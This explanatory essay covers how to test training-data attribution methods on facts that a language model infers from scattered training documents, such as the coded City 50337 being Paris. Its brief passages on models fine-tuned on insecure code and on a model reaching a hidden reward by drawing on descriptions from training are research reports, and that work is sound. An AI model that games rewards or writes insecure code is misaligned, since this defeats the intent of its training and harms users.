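# Testing training-data attribution on facts a language model infers from scattered indirect evidence

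## What attribution methods claim, and why an unstated fact tests them

Training-data attribution is the attempt to estimate how much each document in a language model's training data contributed to one of the model's outputs. Developers want these estimates to debug models and choose data, and *Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, 2026) also lists credit and payment for the data's rights holders as uses. If a model recites a poem, it is fairly clear that an attribution method should find a document containing the poem, but some outputs don't appear in any training document.

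*Connecting the Dots* (2024) reports an output of this kind. The researchers took GPT-3.5, a language model from OpenAI, and trained it further on short questions and answers about a place called "City 50337". One of these documents gives the distance between Santiago and City 50337 as 11,800 kilometres. Others give its distance from other known cities or a compass direction (north of Kinshasa, for instance). No document gives the city's real name. The researchers then asked the model which city the label stands for, with none of the training documents in the prompt, and it could often answer that the city was Paris.

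Which training documents taught the model that City 50337 is Paris? About 5,000 of them concern City 50337, and each one alone is consistent with many places besides Paris.

### What it means for a document to have contributed

A language model takes in text and assigns a probability to every word (or piece of a word) that might come next. It computes these probabilities with a very large set of numbers called parameters, which are adjusted during training. The loss measures how badly the model did on a piece of text, and is high when the model gave a low probability to the word that actually came next. The gradient of the loss lists, for every parameter, how fast the loss would rise or fall if that parameter changed slightly. A training step computes the gradient on a few documents and shifts all the parameters a little in the direction that lowers the loss. Developers first train the model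 on an enormous collection of text, which is called pretraining. Fine-tuning continues the same procedure on a smaller and usually narrower set of documents, as with City 50337.

Training does not record what the model learned from each document. Every step updates the same parameters, and the finished model holds only the accumulated result. Nobody can look up the source of an answer, so researchers must define what it means for a document to contribute to an answer before they can choose a method for attributing it.

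Attribution is usually defined counterfactually. *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (Koh and Liang, 2017) considers how a prediction would change if a given training example had been absent or slightly different. The prediction under study is the query, which consists of a prompt and the answer whose origin someone wants to trace. Here the prompt asks which city City 50337 stands for, and the answer is "Paris". For the Santiago document, the question is how much less probable "Paris" would have been if that document had been missing from the training data and everything else had stayed the same. *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions* (Zhu and Cangelosi, 2025) describes the task of an attribution method as giving every training document a score for the query. Sorting the documents by score produces a ranking, and the method's claim is that the documents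 at the top are the ones that mattered.

Attribution is a stronger claim than resemblance. *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization* (2026) explicitly states that attribution seeks causal influence, not shared wording. A text search for "City 50337" would return the same documents in the same order whether or not the model had trained on them, while an attribution score is supposed to depend on what training did to the model.

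The direct way to get the counterfactual is to take the document out and train again. The same paper treats retraining from scratch as the ground-truth definition of influence and also calls it intractable in most practical settings, since scoring every document this way takes one full training run per document. Three families of method respond to this cost differently:

- Retraining-based methods do carry out the removal, training the model again on chosen subsets of the data and comparing the resulting models.
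- Influence functions avoid retraining and estimate how the query's score would move if a document counted slightly more or less, using gradients and the curvature of the training loss (how quickly the gradient itself changes as the parameters move).
- Gradient similarity leaves out the curvature and scores a document by how closely its gradient matches the gradient of the query, on the reasoning that a training step on such a document also pushes the model towards the answer.

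Hammoudeh and Lowd (2022), in *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation*, group the last two families as gradient-based estimators. *Exploring Training Data Attribution under Limited Access Constraints* (2025) says that gradient-based methods generally need less compute, but that many rely on assumptions about the shape of the loss, such as convexity (a single bowl with one lowest point).

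*Which Influence Are We Estimating?* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) argues that the three families measure different quantities, not one quantity at three levels of precision. On its account, influence is defined only once the behaviour of interest, the change made to the training example, and the process by which the model responds to that change are specified. Leave-one-out retraining removes the example and trains again. An influence function increases the example's weight by an infinitesimal amount and lets the model settle into a new nearby optimum. Gradient similarity increases the weight and lets the model take a single step. Because these are different experiments, they could rank the same documents differently even if each result were computed exactly.

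The behaviour must be chosen with the same care. Most methods use the loss on the query's answer because it is easy to differentiate, but Li and colleagues warn that this loss may be a poor proxy for the behaviour someone wants to explain. Even with all three choices fixed, the result can depend on the random seed of the training run, as Hammoudeh and Lowd point out, so a document's effect is more properly defined as an average over runs.

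### Facts that no document states

A latent fact, such as "City 50337 is Paris", is one that the training documents jointly imply but none of them states. An explicit document states a fact, while an implicit document gives evidence for it without stating it.

The Santiago document shows how implicit evidence works. It places City 50337 on a ring around Santiago with a radius of 11,800 kilometres, which passes through Paris and many other places. The distance from a second city gives another ring, which generally crosses the first at two points, and the distance from a third city usually settles which point is correct. The experimenters rounded the distances and added noise, so the rings are really broad bands, and it may take more than three to identify the city as Paris.

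Whether a document is explicit or implicit depends on the fact in question. The Santiago document is explicit about the 11,800 kilometres between the two cities, but implicit about City 50337 being Paris. A sentence placing City 50337 in France would be explicit about the country and implicit about the city's identity. Researchers therefore cannot label a training set once and use those labels for every query.

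The model here infers a latent fact from evidence spread across training documents and uses it with none of them in the prompt. *Connecting the Dots* introduced the name "inductive out-of-context reasoning" for this ability. The "context" is the prompt the model sees when it answers, and "inductive" means that the model combines many observations. *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) defines the ability more briefly as inferring common patterns from observations in the training data.

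The definition in *Connecting the Dots* also has a requirement about the test questions. They must differ in form from the training documents, and the model must need the latent fact to do well on them. A model that only got better at predicting distances to City 50337 would not qualify. A model that can say what people eat there has to have worked out, in some sense, where it is. (Whether "reasoning" is a good word for this is open to argument. Fine-tuning may do no more than tie a new label to a concept of Paris that the model already had, and the attribution problem would be the same.)

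The paper gives a safety reason for studying such facts. A developer might delete every passage that states dangerous knowledge, such as how to synthesise a pathogen, but leave ordinary descriptions of laboratory protocols from which a model could infer it. The developer would then want to know which of the remaining documents to remove. This is an attribution question about a latent fact, and searching for the dangerous statement would not answer it because the statement is already gone.

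### Why the experimenter has to plant the fact

Testing an attribution method requires a list of the documents that were actually responsible, and ordinary text doesn't come with one. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) notes that dozens of differently worded articles may say that Marie Curie was born in Warsaw. If a method ranks one of those articles first, the model may have learned the fact there, or it may have already learned it from thirty others, in which case the article changed nothing. Reading the article can't show which happened, and retraining a large model to find out is too expensive to do routinely.

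An answer key that takes less work to build is a list of the documents that state the fact, but it brings back the confusion between influence and resemblance. According to *DATE-LM* (2025), a benchmark for attribution methods, the supporting documents in earlier factual tests often share wording with the queries. A text-search score such as BM25, which counts shared words and ignores the model, can therefore do well without attributing anything. Attribution scores can have the same problem. Sindlinger and colleagues warn that a document may score highly because it shares some other feature with the query that tends to occur alongside the fact.

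A key made of statements also assumes that models learn facts from statements, which is doubtful as a general rule. Sindlinger and colleagues cite earlier work in which models recalled facts even though the researchers could find no training text mentioning both things the fact connects. The researchers explained this by the models' guessing habits and by transfer from related facts.

A similar puzzle arises in grammar, where *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026) describes experiments in which models learned a grammatical phenomenon even after researchers removed direct examples of it from the training text. The paper interprets this as showing that indirect evidence must have been present, but removing the direct examples does not identify which sentences supplied it. Sindlinger and colleagues are more cautious and ask whether leftover word co-occurrence patterns might explain part of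 the result. This is hard to rule out with natural text because nobody knows everything it contains.

Planting a fact avoids most of this. The experimenter invents a fact that nobody could have written about, writes documents that convey it, and trains the model on them. Yu and colleagues do this with made-up functions and sorting rules, so the documents defining each fact are the only possible source of the model's knowledge of it. City 50337 works the same way. Its label is a random string of digits, so nothing in the pretraining text could have connected it with Paris, and the experimenters know exactly which documents they wrote about it.

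The key that planting provides covers only the link between the label and the city. It leaves out the geography that the model needed to make use of the distances, which came from pretraining documents that the experimenters never saw. Those documents also contributed in a counterfactual sense, because the model could not have found Paris if all of them were removed. A model asked to name an unknown city might also say "Paris" simply because Paris is famous, so the experimenter has to check that the planted documents made the difference. The key also lists documents without weighting them. The Santiago document carried evidence about City 50337 by construction, but the key does not show how much of the model's answer came from that document and how much from one about Kinshasa.

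### One source or many

Suppose only one training document had mentioned City 50337, and it had stated that the city is Paris. A model retrained without that document would have no way to learn the answer. The leave-one-out effect, which is the change in the query's score when one document is removed and the model is retrained, would therefore be large. A working attribution method should rank that document first, and anyone could confirm the result by reading it.

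Now suppose we remove the Santiago document from the real training data. The roughly 5,000 remaining documents about City 50337 together locate it about as well as before, so the leave-one-out effect should be close to zero. The same should be true for nearly every other document in the set. If we remove the whole set, though, the model can only guess. The group effect, which is the change in the score when a whole set of documents is removed, would therefore be large.

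Suppose a model trains on ten distance documents and can name the city whenever it has seen at least three of them. Removing any one document leaves nine, so each leave-one-out effect is zero, and so is their sum. But if all ten are removed, the model can no longer name the city. Someone who tested the documents one at a time would wrongly conclude that none of them had helped teach the model the fact.

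Real cases are less clean, but Hammoudeh and Lowd report the same tendency: related training examples generally influence a prediction as a group, with a combined effect much larger than the sum of their individual effects. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) adds that leaving out one example among millions or billions generally changes a model's overall behaviour very little, so individual effects should be small in any case.

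Removing one document should also change little if fifty documents all state explicitly that City 50337 is Paris, because the others repeat the fact. But any of the fifty could have taught the fact alone, and each is recognisable as a source without reading the others. The Santiago document alone supports Paris no more than it supports any other place on the ring, so it could only have taught the fact in combination with other documents. A method that examines documents one at a time may therefore find little in it that points to Paris.

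The evaluation by Sindlinger and colleagues shows how much a test can depend on this distinction. They require that filtering can isolate the property being traced, and that specific training examples carry the property rather than it emerging from interactions across examples. They call this an idealisation, since a model may acquire a property by combining things it learned separately, and then no filtered subset of the data fully isolates it. City 50337 meets the first condition as far as the planted evidence goes, because the experimenters can remove every document that mentions the label, but it fails the second by design.

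## Building a training set in which the fact is never stated

An experimenter plants a fact such as "City 50337 is Paris" by choosing a hidden value (here, Paris) and generating both the training documents and the test questions from it. *Connecting the Dots* describes five tasks built this way, including Locations, which contains the City 50337 example. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on all five tasks and GPT-4, a stronger OpenAI model, on four of them. Each run in the table is a separate fine-tuning.

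| Task | What one training document gives | Hidden value | Documents per run | Runs (GPT-3.5 / GPT-4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Locations | Distance or direction between a coded city and another city | Which city the code stands for | 25,225 | 10 / 5 |
| Coins | The result of one coin flip | The coin's probability of heads | 6,000 | 24 / 8 |
| Functions | A named function's output for one input | The function's definition | 96,000 | 10 / 0 |
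| Mixture of Functions | Three inputs and outputs of an unnamed function | Which two functions are in use | 6,000 | 20 / 10 |
| Parity Learning | Whether a sum of four to six variables is odd or even | Each variable's value, 0 or 1 | 32,000 | 10 / 5 |

### What one document contributes

Locations has five coded cities: Paris, São Paulo, Tokyo, New York and Lagos. Each has 5,045 documents but far fewer separate pieces of evidence. The researchers paired each coded city with 500 known cities and asked for the distance and direction between them, wording each question five ways, which makes 5,000 documents. The other 45 compare the coded city with the other coded cities or with itself. Removing one document usually leaves four rewordings of the same question. Every known city is at least 2,000 kilometres away, because a distance of 20 kilometres from Versailles would nearly identify Paris. The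 researchers then test whether the model can name the city, its country or a food people commonly eat there.

Each document in Coins is a few lines of Python code that flip a named coin, such as KLS, followed by the result. Two of the four coins are fair, one favours heads, and one favours tails equally strongly. The favoured side comes up 70% of the time in half of the runs and 80% in the other half, and in the hardest test the model must choose between these two numbers. If KLS favours heads, each head raises the odds of 80% against 70% by a factor of 0.8/0.7, or about 1.14, while each tail lowers them by a factor of 0.3/0.2, or 1.5. The researchers calculate that anyone would need at least 122 flips to choose correctly nine times out of ten.

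If the correct answer for KLS is "70%" and the alternative is "80%", the documents reporting tails support the correct answer and those reporting heads count against it, even though the coin favours heads. A list of all the KLS documents would correctly identify the evidence, but it wouldn't show which documents support the answer and which count against it. Many of the documents are also exact copies. The training set has only 120 distinct documents, and a coin's bias is represented by how often each one appears. For an 80% coin, each heads document appears 80 times and the matching tails document 20 times. An attribution method would have to give all 80 copies the same score unless it took account of when the model saw each one.

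A document in Functions imports two functions with meaningless names, such as `kwoats` and `adarnq`, applies one of them to a number and prints the result. In one example, `kwoats` turns −75 into −19 (it divides by 4 and rounds down). The model has to learn 19 such functions, and it is tested on writing a definition, choosing a description or finding an input that produces a given output. The example document mentions `adarnq` but contains no evidence about what it computes. This makes the document a ready-made distractor, because a text search for `adarnq` would return it along with the documents that do contain that evidence.

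In Mixture of Functions, the functions are never named. Each run uses two of five possible functions. In one document, 76 might become 75, 45 become 44 and −19 become −20, while in the next every input is tripled. In the test, the model has to select from a list both functions that could have produced the outputs, and no others. A text search has no function name to match, although the researchers began these questions with a prompt in the training format with its outputs blanked out.

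Parity Learning uses eight variables, each equal to 0 or 1. A document that gives the parity of a sum (whether it is odd or even) usually rules out half of the 256 possible assignments without determining any single variable. In the tests, the model has to print a variable's value or use it in other code.

The researchers drew the variables with replacement, so the same variable can appear twice in a sum and cancel out. A document about A + A + B + B + C, for example, is enough by itself to reveal the value of C. Counting the possible draws shows that about 18% of the five-variable documents reduce to a single variable in this way, or about 6% of the training set if the three lengths are equally common. The result is still interesting because the model has to work out the cancellation. But these documents are much stronger sources than the others, and an attribution answer key that treated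 all the documents alike would not reflect that difference.

### How well the models inferred the hidden values

On the multiple-choice questions in Locations, the researchers compared the fine-tuned model with one that had not been fine-tuned, to allow for a model's general tendency to answer "Paris". Models that have not been fine-tuned often refuse to answer open questions about City 50337, which would make them too easy to beat, so for those questions the researchers used a different baseline: how often the fine-tuned model gives the same answer when asked about a different label. In Functions, a model that names one of the 19 definitions at random would score 1/19 on this baseline.

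GPT-3.5 beat the baselines in all five tasks, though not on every test. It named the right city 56% of the time on average and gave the right food a 57% probability when the alternatives came from neighbouring countries. In Parity Learning, it gave the correct value of a variable an average probability of 80%. In Mixture of Functions, it did poorly in absolute terms but still better than the baseline.

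The choice of hidden value made a large difference. GPT-3.5 had a strong preference for famous cities, so the researchers used those. When the true city was Ankara, the fine-tuned model tended to answer Istanbul, even if the training data included distances to nearby Turkish cities. Two very similar functions also gave very different results. The model could define x − 1 about 65% of the time but showed no sign of being able to define x + 5, often answering x + 1, x + 2 or x + 3 instead. It seems to have learned that the function adds a small number, but it couldn't say which one. Difficulty alone doesn't explain this, because models in a separate experiment could define functions such as x + 883.

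Coins shows that a model can learn from evidence without giving the right answer. When asked to choose between 70% and 80%, every model preferred 80%, but the models trained on 80% coins preferred it more strongly. The researchers could correctly classify 22 of the 24 GPT-3.5 runs and all 8 GPT-4 runs from the probabilities alone. The models also learned an exaggerated bias, predicting the favoured side of an 80% coin more than 90% of the time.

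GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on all four tasks that both models attempted. On three of them, it was no better than GPT-3.5 at predicting new documents like those in its training set, so its advantage there didn't come from fitting the data more closely. A low training loss therefore doesn't show that a model has inferred the hidden value.

The researchers also tried putting the documents in the prompt instead of fine-tuning on them. With up to 200 relevant documents and no room for written reasoning, GPT-3.5 essentially failed on Locations, Coins and Parity Learning. On the two function tasks, it beat the baseline but did worse overall than the fine-tuned models. The researchers take this as evidence that the fine-tuned models worked out the values during training rather than recalling memorised documents when questioned. If so, the training updates built the link between City 50337 and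 Paris, and gradient-based attribution tries to trace those updates. The comparison isn't conclusive, since 200 documents are far fewer than 5,000 and the researchers made no special effort to improve the prompts.

### Facts split between documents

In earlier experiments, Berglund, Cooper Stickland and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned models on descriptions instead of observations. The training documents in *Taken out of context* described seven fictional chatbots, with statements such as "The Pangolin chatbot responds in German to all questions". The researchers then asked a question in English and told the model to answer as Pangolin. The documents are explicit about what Pangolin does, but the training set contains no examples of Pangolin doing it.

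Training on 300 copies of each description didn't work. The largest GPT-3 model then behaved correctly at most 6% of the time, compared with 2% before training, and the researchers attributed the difference to noise in their scoring. When they replaced the copies with 300 paraphrases ("Want German? Talk to Pangolin"), accuracy rose to 17%. Adding demonstrations of other chatbots at work did not help without the paraphrases. This complicates attribution, because the rewording a model needs to use a fact also ensures that no single document matters much.

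In a harder version, some documents say that a company called Latent made Pangolin, others say that Pangolin replies in German, and the prompt mentions only Latent's assistant. Inferring that this assistant replies in German takes two documents, so it is a latent fact in the sense used here. The best model reached 9%.

The same researchers planted a different kind of latent fact, which of two sources is reliable. They attributed descriptions of 60 chatbots to two invented outlets, TechNews and BusinessNews, which disagreed about what each chatbot does. For 40 of the chatbots, further documents with no source attached agreed with one outlet or the other. The training data never stated which outlet was reliable. When the unsourced documents agreed with TechNews on 75% of these 40 chatbots, the model's answers matched TechNews on 92% of the remaining 20. When they agreed with each outlet half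 of the time, the model's answers matched TechNews on 60%. An answer that matches TechNews has both kinds of source, because the TechNews description of the chatbot states it and the documents about the 40 other chatbots are the evidence for believing TechNews.

Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024), in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, tested two-document inferences more strictly. They invented 693 pairs of facts, such as "Russ is married to Hay" and "Hay was born in Showing" (a made-up city). Each pair had a combined question, in this case which city Russ's spouse was born in, that takes two steps, or hops, to answer. They trained every model on both facts in each pair, with 30 phrasings per fact. For 450 of the pairs, they also trained the models on the combined question and its answer, to teach them how such questions work. They then tested the models on the other 243 pairs.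 The models were GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and two open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, Meta's Llama 3 8B and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 7B.

All four models could recall the separate facts, and they could usually combine them if they wrote out the steps. When they had to answer directly, they did no better than chance. For the two open models, the researchers also compared the loss on the correct answers with the loss on answers shuffled between questions, and the losses were nearly the same. Learning both documents had not made the right city any more probable.

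Llama 3 8B did better than chance when both facts appeared in the same document, but then the evidence is no longer scattered. The model also succeeded about 20% of the time when one of the facts came from pretraining. For example, after learning that a fictional person's favourite programming language is Scala, it could sometimes name the creator of that person's favourite language. City 50337 resembles this case because the label is new but the model already knows what people eat in Paris. That may be part of why it could answer the food questions, though Balesni and colleagues found the difference between their two settings surprising and left the explanation open.

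Lin, Chen and Xu (2025), in *Unveiling the Mechanisms of Multi-Hop Reasoning in Transformers via Identity Bridge*, found that a small change to the training data helps transformers, the type of neural network behind current language models, combine two invented facts. Small transformers learned that a leads to b and that b leads to c, but failed when asked to go from a to c. When the training data also included documents in which b leads to b, the models succeeded almost every time in the simplest setting, although accuracy fell as the researchers added more relations.

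They explain this with a simplified model that keeps a row of scores for each input symbol and adds up the rows to choose its output:

1. The documents leading from b to b and from b to c give b's row high scores for both b and c.
2. The documents leading from a to b give a's row a high score for b.
3. Training favours solutions in which the rows share a few common patterns, so a's row takes on the high score for c as well.

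The model learns a direct association between a and c, not a two-step inference. The added documents mention neither a nor c, so they are not evidence for the fact, but accuracy closely followed the share of them that the researchers kept. This matters for attribution because an answer key containing only the evidence would leave out documents that the answer depended on.

### Invented words and indirect evidence

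Oba, Oseki and colleagues (2024), in *Can Language Models Induce Grammatical Knowledge from Indirect Evidence?*, inserted sentences with invented words into 675,000 sentences from Wikipedia and trained a small model on the result from scratch. The test asks the model to choose between a grammatical and an ungrammatical sentence. For example, it should prefer "X has devoted herself" to "X has devoted himself" if the training data treated the invented word X as feminine. The researchers varied how directly the inserted sentences showed this:

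- Direct evidence is the correct test sentence itself.
- Lexically indirect evidence has the same structure with different words, such as "X is painting herself".
- Syntactically indirect evidence has a different structure, such as "X judges her work".

They inserted each sentence up to 100 times and tested seven grammatical patterns. Direct evidence generally helped more as its frequency increased. Lexically indirect evidence helped in about half of the patterns, and syntactically indirect evidence rarely helped.

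In one case, planted sentences had the opposite of their intended effect. The sentence "every lion hunts what no prey can X" shows a human reader that X takes an object, which is whatever the lion hunts. But X is the last word, and the model seems to have learned that nothing follows it. The more often such sentences appeared in training, the less often the model chose the test sentence in which X has an object, even though the experimenter had labelled them as evidence for that answer. The experimenter therefore has to retrain the model to find out what planted documents did, because a list of them records only what they were intended to do.

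The study also shows that an invented word can easily give away the answer. The main experiments used artificial tags as the invented words. When the researchers used natural-looking words instead, the model scored between 81% and 91% on three patterns without having seen any of the inserted sentences, probably because a plural "s" gave the answer away. With the tags, it scored between 47% and 62%. But the tags didn't prevent this problem in every pattern. On the one that tests whether a verb needs an object, a model that had never seen the tag in a sentence already chose correctly about 90% of the time, which left little for the inserted sentences to explain.

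### Planted behaviour

In experiments from 2025, researchers planted evidence about the model itself. *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (2025) describes models fine-tuned on choices that all fit a pattern, such as always taking the risky option. In some circumstances, the models could then describe themselves as risky. *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences* (2026) recounts similar cases. A model fine-tuned on insecure code could describe its code as insecure, and one trained to give 19th-century names for birds began to act more generally as if it were in the 19th century.

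*Out-of-Context Abduction* classifies a model's description of behaviour it learned in this way as inductive out-of-context reasoning. These cases are less useful than City 50337 for testing attribution. Nearly every training document shows the same tendency, so one document already suggests the answer, and a method that ranked the documents at random would still put relevant ones at the top. An experimenter would have to mix in unrelated documents. Locations already includes such documents, because those about Tokyo are mostly irrelevant to a question about Paris.

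### What to check before testing attribution

These experiments suggest four conditions that a planted fact has to meet. They are easiest to state with a little notation. Let D be the whole training set, E the documents planted as evidence for the fact, and s(D) the query's score after training on D, for example the log-probability of "Paris". The group effect of the evidence is then

s(D) − s(D without E).

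An attribution test needs this difference to be large, and it needs the difference to come from combining documents.

**The fact is absent from pretraining.** Assigning labels at random ensures this. *Connecting the Dots* also added up to 200 kilometres of random error to the distances so that they would not exactly match figures the model had memorised. Random labels can't remove the model's general preferences, though, as the example of Ankara and Istanbul shows. The concept behind the label does have to be in pretraining.

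**No document gives the fact away.** Searching for the words "City 50337 is Paris" is not enough to check this. Some of the cancelling sums in Parity Learning determine a variable's value, though it is never written out. The label itself can be a clue, as with the plural "s". So can other planted facts, since a model that has identified four of the coded cities could pick the fifth by elimination if the question offers exactly those five as options.

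**The model answers correctly.** An average over many facts doesn't show that the model answers correctly on any one of them. The model scored 65% on x − 1 and near zero on x + 5, so it would not be an error for an attribution method to find no sources for x + 5. The experimenter should check each query on the same trained model whose answers the method will trace, because results can differ between training runs.

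The most direct check is to train a model without the evidence, E, and confirm that it doesn't know the fact. This check also takes the most compute. The baselines in *Connecting the Dots* use an untrained model or a question about the wrong label instead of retraining without E. For City 50337, retraining without E would mean fine-tuning on only the other four cities and then asking about City 50337.

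Berglund and colleagues ran a control of this kind. They trained one model on all the chatbot descriptions and another on the same data without the descriptions of Pangolin, which made up less than 10% of the documents. Both models then went through further training that rewarded positive film reviews and gave a much larger reward for answering in German, which the prompt did not mention. After 500 steps, the model trained on the Pangolin descriptions answered in German 88% of the time, while the control model never discovered the larger reward. These results are averages over 50 combinations of random seeds, so they are unlikely to be due to chance.

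### When the inference fails

If the model hasn't inferred the fact, then s(D) is about the same as s(D without E), and there is nothing to attribute. The methods will still produce a ranking, because an influence function or a gradient comparison needs only a prompt and an answer, and the experimenter can supply the correct answer even if the model would never give it. In the experiments of Balesni and colleagues, the documents about Russ and Hay did not make "Showing" any more likely as an answer to the question about Russ's spouse. A method that ranked those documents at the top would appear to succeed, but it would only have found documents that resemble the query, which a text search can do. A ranking that left them out would be no worse as an account of what caused the answer.

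An attribution test can still use a fact that the model has only partly inferred. In Coins, the evidence moved the probabilities even though every model preferred the same answer. Similarly, when Balesni and colleagues put facts about ten other invented couples between the two relevant facts in a single document, accuracy fell to chance, but the loss on the correct answer remained better than chance. The test should therefore score a probability or a loss, not a count of correct answers, and it needs enough runs to tell a small shift from noise.

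Methods that use gradients need the model's parameters, which OpenAI does not release for GPT-3.5 or GPT-4, and most of the successes in *Connecting the Dots* come from those two models. The exception is Parity Learning, where the researchers also fine-tuned two open models, Llama 3 8B and 70B, and both beat the baseline. They used 384,000 training examples for these models, 12 times as many as for GPT-3.5. However, Llama 3 8B failed to combine two invented facts from separate documents, and the even smaller model in the study by Oba and colleagues failed on most of the indirect evidence.

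The two open models that failed the two-hop test, Llama 3 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, date from 2024, and newer open models of the same size may infer more. Even so, many facts planted in a small model will probably fail the third condition. Dropping those facts is legitimate, but it leaves the easier ones: famous cities, simple functions, and inferences that end in something the model already knew. An attribution method that works on these might still fail on the harder inferences that only larger models make, and computing gradients and retraining both take much more compute for larger models.

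## Deciding what counts as a correct ranking

An attribution method ranks every document by its score for the query about City 50337. Judging this ranking requires an answer key, which separates the documents that belong near the top from the rest, and a metric, which scores the ranking against the key. Either choice can determine which method scores best, because the methods produce quite different rankings. In *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods*, Schoenegger and Roth (2026) compared twelve methods on the same models and found little agreement between methods that use different information, such as gradients and shared words.

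### Three answer keys

The easiest answer key to produce is membership by construction, which lists the documents that the experimenter wrote as evidence. The list exists before training starts and requires no judgement about what the model did, so it is the same whether or not the model inferred the fact.

A construction key can also mark a correct ranking as wrong. In the Coins task, for instance, some documents about a coin count against the correct answer. Schoenegger and Roth point out that documents can be sorted by a gradient-based score either from most helpful to most harmful or by the score's size regardless of sign. A method that sorts from helpful to harmful should put the documents that count against the answer at the bottom, but a key that lists every document about the coin would lower the method's score for doing so.

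An entailment key lists the documents whose text states or implies the fact. Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, needed such a key for 365 million web passages, too many to label by hand. They used a language model to score each passage, three sentences at a time, on how strongly it supports the fact, and counted the passage as entailing the fact if its highest score reached 0.5. A manual check found a false positive rate of 13% and a false negative rate of 11%.

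Whether a text implies a fact depends on what background knowledge the judge may assume. In *Towards Tracing Factual Knowledge in Language Models Back to the Training Data*, Akyürek, Bolukbasi and colleagues (2022) give the example of a model that knows Barack Obama was born in Hawaii. It could have learned this from a sentence that says so or from "Obama was born in Honolulu". A judge who knows where Honolulu is would accept both sentences, but the labels in their dataset of real facts include only sentences that state the fact directly. They also built a dataset of invented facts, designed so that no fact could be inferred from another. This makes the labels cleaner but leaves no latent facts to trace.

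The third key ranks documents by causal effect, so a document belongs near the top if removing it changes the answer. This is the only one of the three that depends on the trained model, and it is the closest to what attribution methods are said to find. *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* (Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) calls this contributive attribution and distinguishes it from corroborative attribution, which looks for sources that support an output. An entailment key tests for corroboration. A causal key also has to specify the change whose effect it measures, which here is removing the document and retraining the model.

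### Why entailment rejects every implicit document

Suppose 1,000 cities are equally likely to be City 50337, and any one distance fits Paris and about 5% of the others. The Santiago document then raises the probability of Paris twentyfold, from 0.1% to about 2%, but a judge with a threshold of 50% would mark it as irrelevant. The judge would also reject a document about Sydney and each of the others, although together the documents leave no real doubt that the city is Paris.

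Judging documents in combination doesn't easily fix this. If the distances rule out cities independently, two of them bring the probability of Paris to about 29% and three bring it to about 89%. The third document crosses the threshold, but any of the three could have been third. If the judge instead checks whether a document adds anything to all the others, no document qualifies, because hundreds of other distances already identify the city. And if the judge accepts every document that belongs to some sufficient set of three, all the distances for City 50337 qualify, and the result is the same as the construction key.

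An experimenter could instead grade each document by how much it raises the probability of Paris. This would credit the Santiago document for its twentyfold increase, and in Parity Learning it would rank the sums that reduce to one variable above the rest. But these grades apply to an ideal reasoner with a fixed list of candidate cities. A model may learn more from a weak document about a city it knows well than from a strong one about a city it barely knows.

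### One pool under three keys

The following example design is based on the Locations task and uses invented numbers. The query asks which city City 50337 is, the answer is "Paris", and the pool contains 3,010 documents of four kinds.

| Documents | Number | Written as evidence? | Implies the fact by itself? | Does the answer change if the whole group goes? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statements that City 50337 is Paris | 10 | Yes | Yes | Probably not, because the distances remain |
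| Distances to City 50337 | 500 | Yes | No | Only if the statements are absent too |
| Distances to four other coded cities | 2,000 | No | No | Possibly a little |
| Distractors that mention City 50337 | 500 | No | No | It shouldn't |

The original task has no explicit statements. Adding ten of them to the pool makes the fact no longer latent for a model trained on it, so the experimenter should train two models, one on the whole pool and one without the ten statements. The experimenter can then use the model trained without them to test whether a method can trace a latent fact, and the other to see how the method ranks explicit documents against implicit ones.

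Under the construction key, the 510 statements and distances for City 50337 belong at the top, in any order. Under the entailment key, only the ten statements belong there, and the distances should rank no higher than distractors. The entailment key is empty for the model trained without the statements. A method that put the ten statements first and shuffled everything else would score perfectly under the entailment key. Under the construction key, its top 510 places would contain about 93 of the 510 sources, or 18%, barely better than the 17% expected from a random ranking.

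The causal key gives no simple order for the model trained on everything. If the statements and the distances are each enough to teach the fact, the model's answer changes only when both groups are removed. For the model trained without the statements, removing any one of the 500 distances would have almost no effect, because they matter only as a group. A causal key made of single-document effects would therefore give them nearly equal scores, and random variation between training runs would decide their order.

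The distances to the other coded cities might also matter, even though they contain no evidence about City 50337. They give the model practice at relating coded labels to places, so a model trained without them might make worse use of the evidence it has. If so, they would count as sources under the causal key but not under the other two.

For a latent fact, the construction key is the most practical standard, checked by removing the whole group of documents and retraining. If the model can still name Paris without the 500 distances, the key does not describe what the model relied on. Entailment is useful for labelling the explicit documents in a mixed pool, but it cannot measure success on the implicit ones. The choice of standard matters even for ordinary facts, since Chang and colleagues found that one method can do best when judged by entailment and another when judged by effect on the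 model.

### The name shortcut

The query contains the label "City 50337", and so does every distance document for that city. BM25 gives rare words more weight, so the label largely determines its ranking. If the pool had no distractors, BM25 would put the 510 sources at the top and get a perfect score regardless of what the model had learned.

A gradient-based method could take the same shortcut as text search, ranking a document highly because training on it changes how the model processes the label, whether or not the document helps to locate the city. Three controls can separate the effect of the label from that of the evidence.

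One option is to add distractors that contain the city's name but no evidence, such as "Company XYZ last updated the record for City 50337 in March". With 500 of these in the pool, BM25 could not easily distinguish them from the documents that give distances, and its score would fall to about half. The distractors must contain no facts about the city itself, because even a remark about its population or weather would be evidence.

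The distractors also have to include the name itself. Yu and colleagues ask about their made-up functions with phrases such as "The output of", followed by the function's name and an input. Their distractors copy this phrasing but use a different, irrelevant function. BM25 still did well, which the researchers attribute to the unique function names linking each query to its sources. They couldn't construct clear distractors for their sorting rules because each rule uses its own set of words.

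A second control is to leave the name out of the query or make it uninformative. *Connecting the Dots* includes a suitable question, which lists all five coded cities and asks which one is in France. The model answers with a letter. A text search on this question matches the documents about all five cities about equally well, so it does not favor those about City 50337. The Mixture of Functions task uses no names, but every document in it is evidence, so the experimenter would have to mix in unrelated documents.

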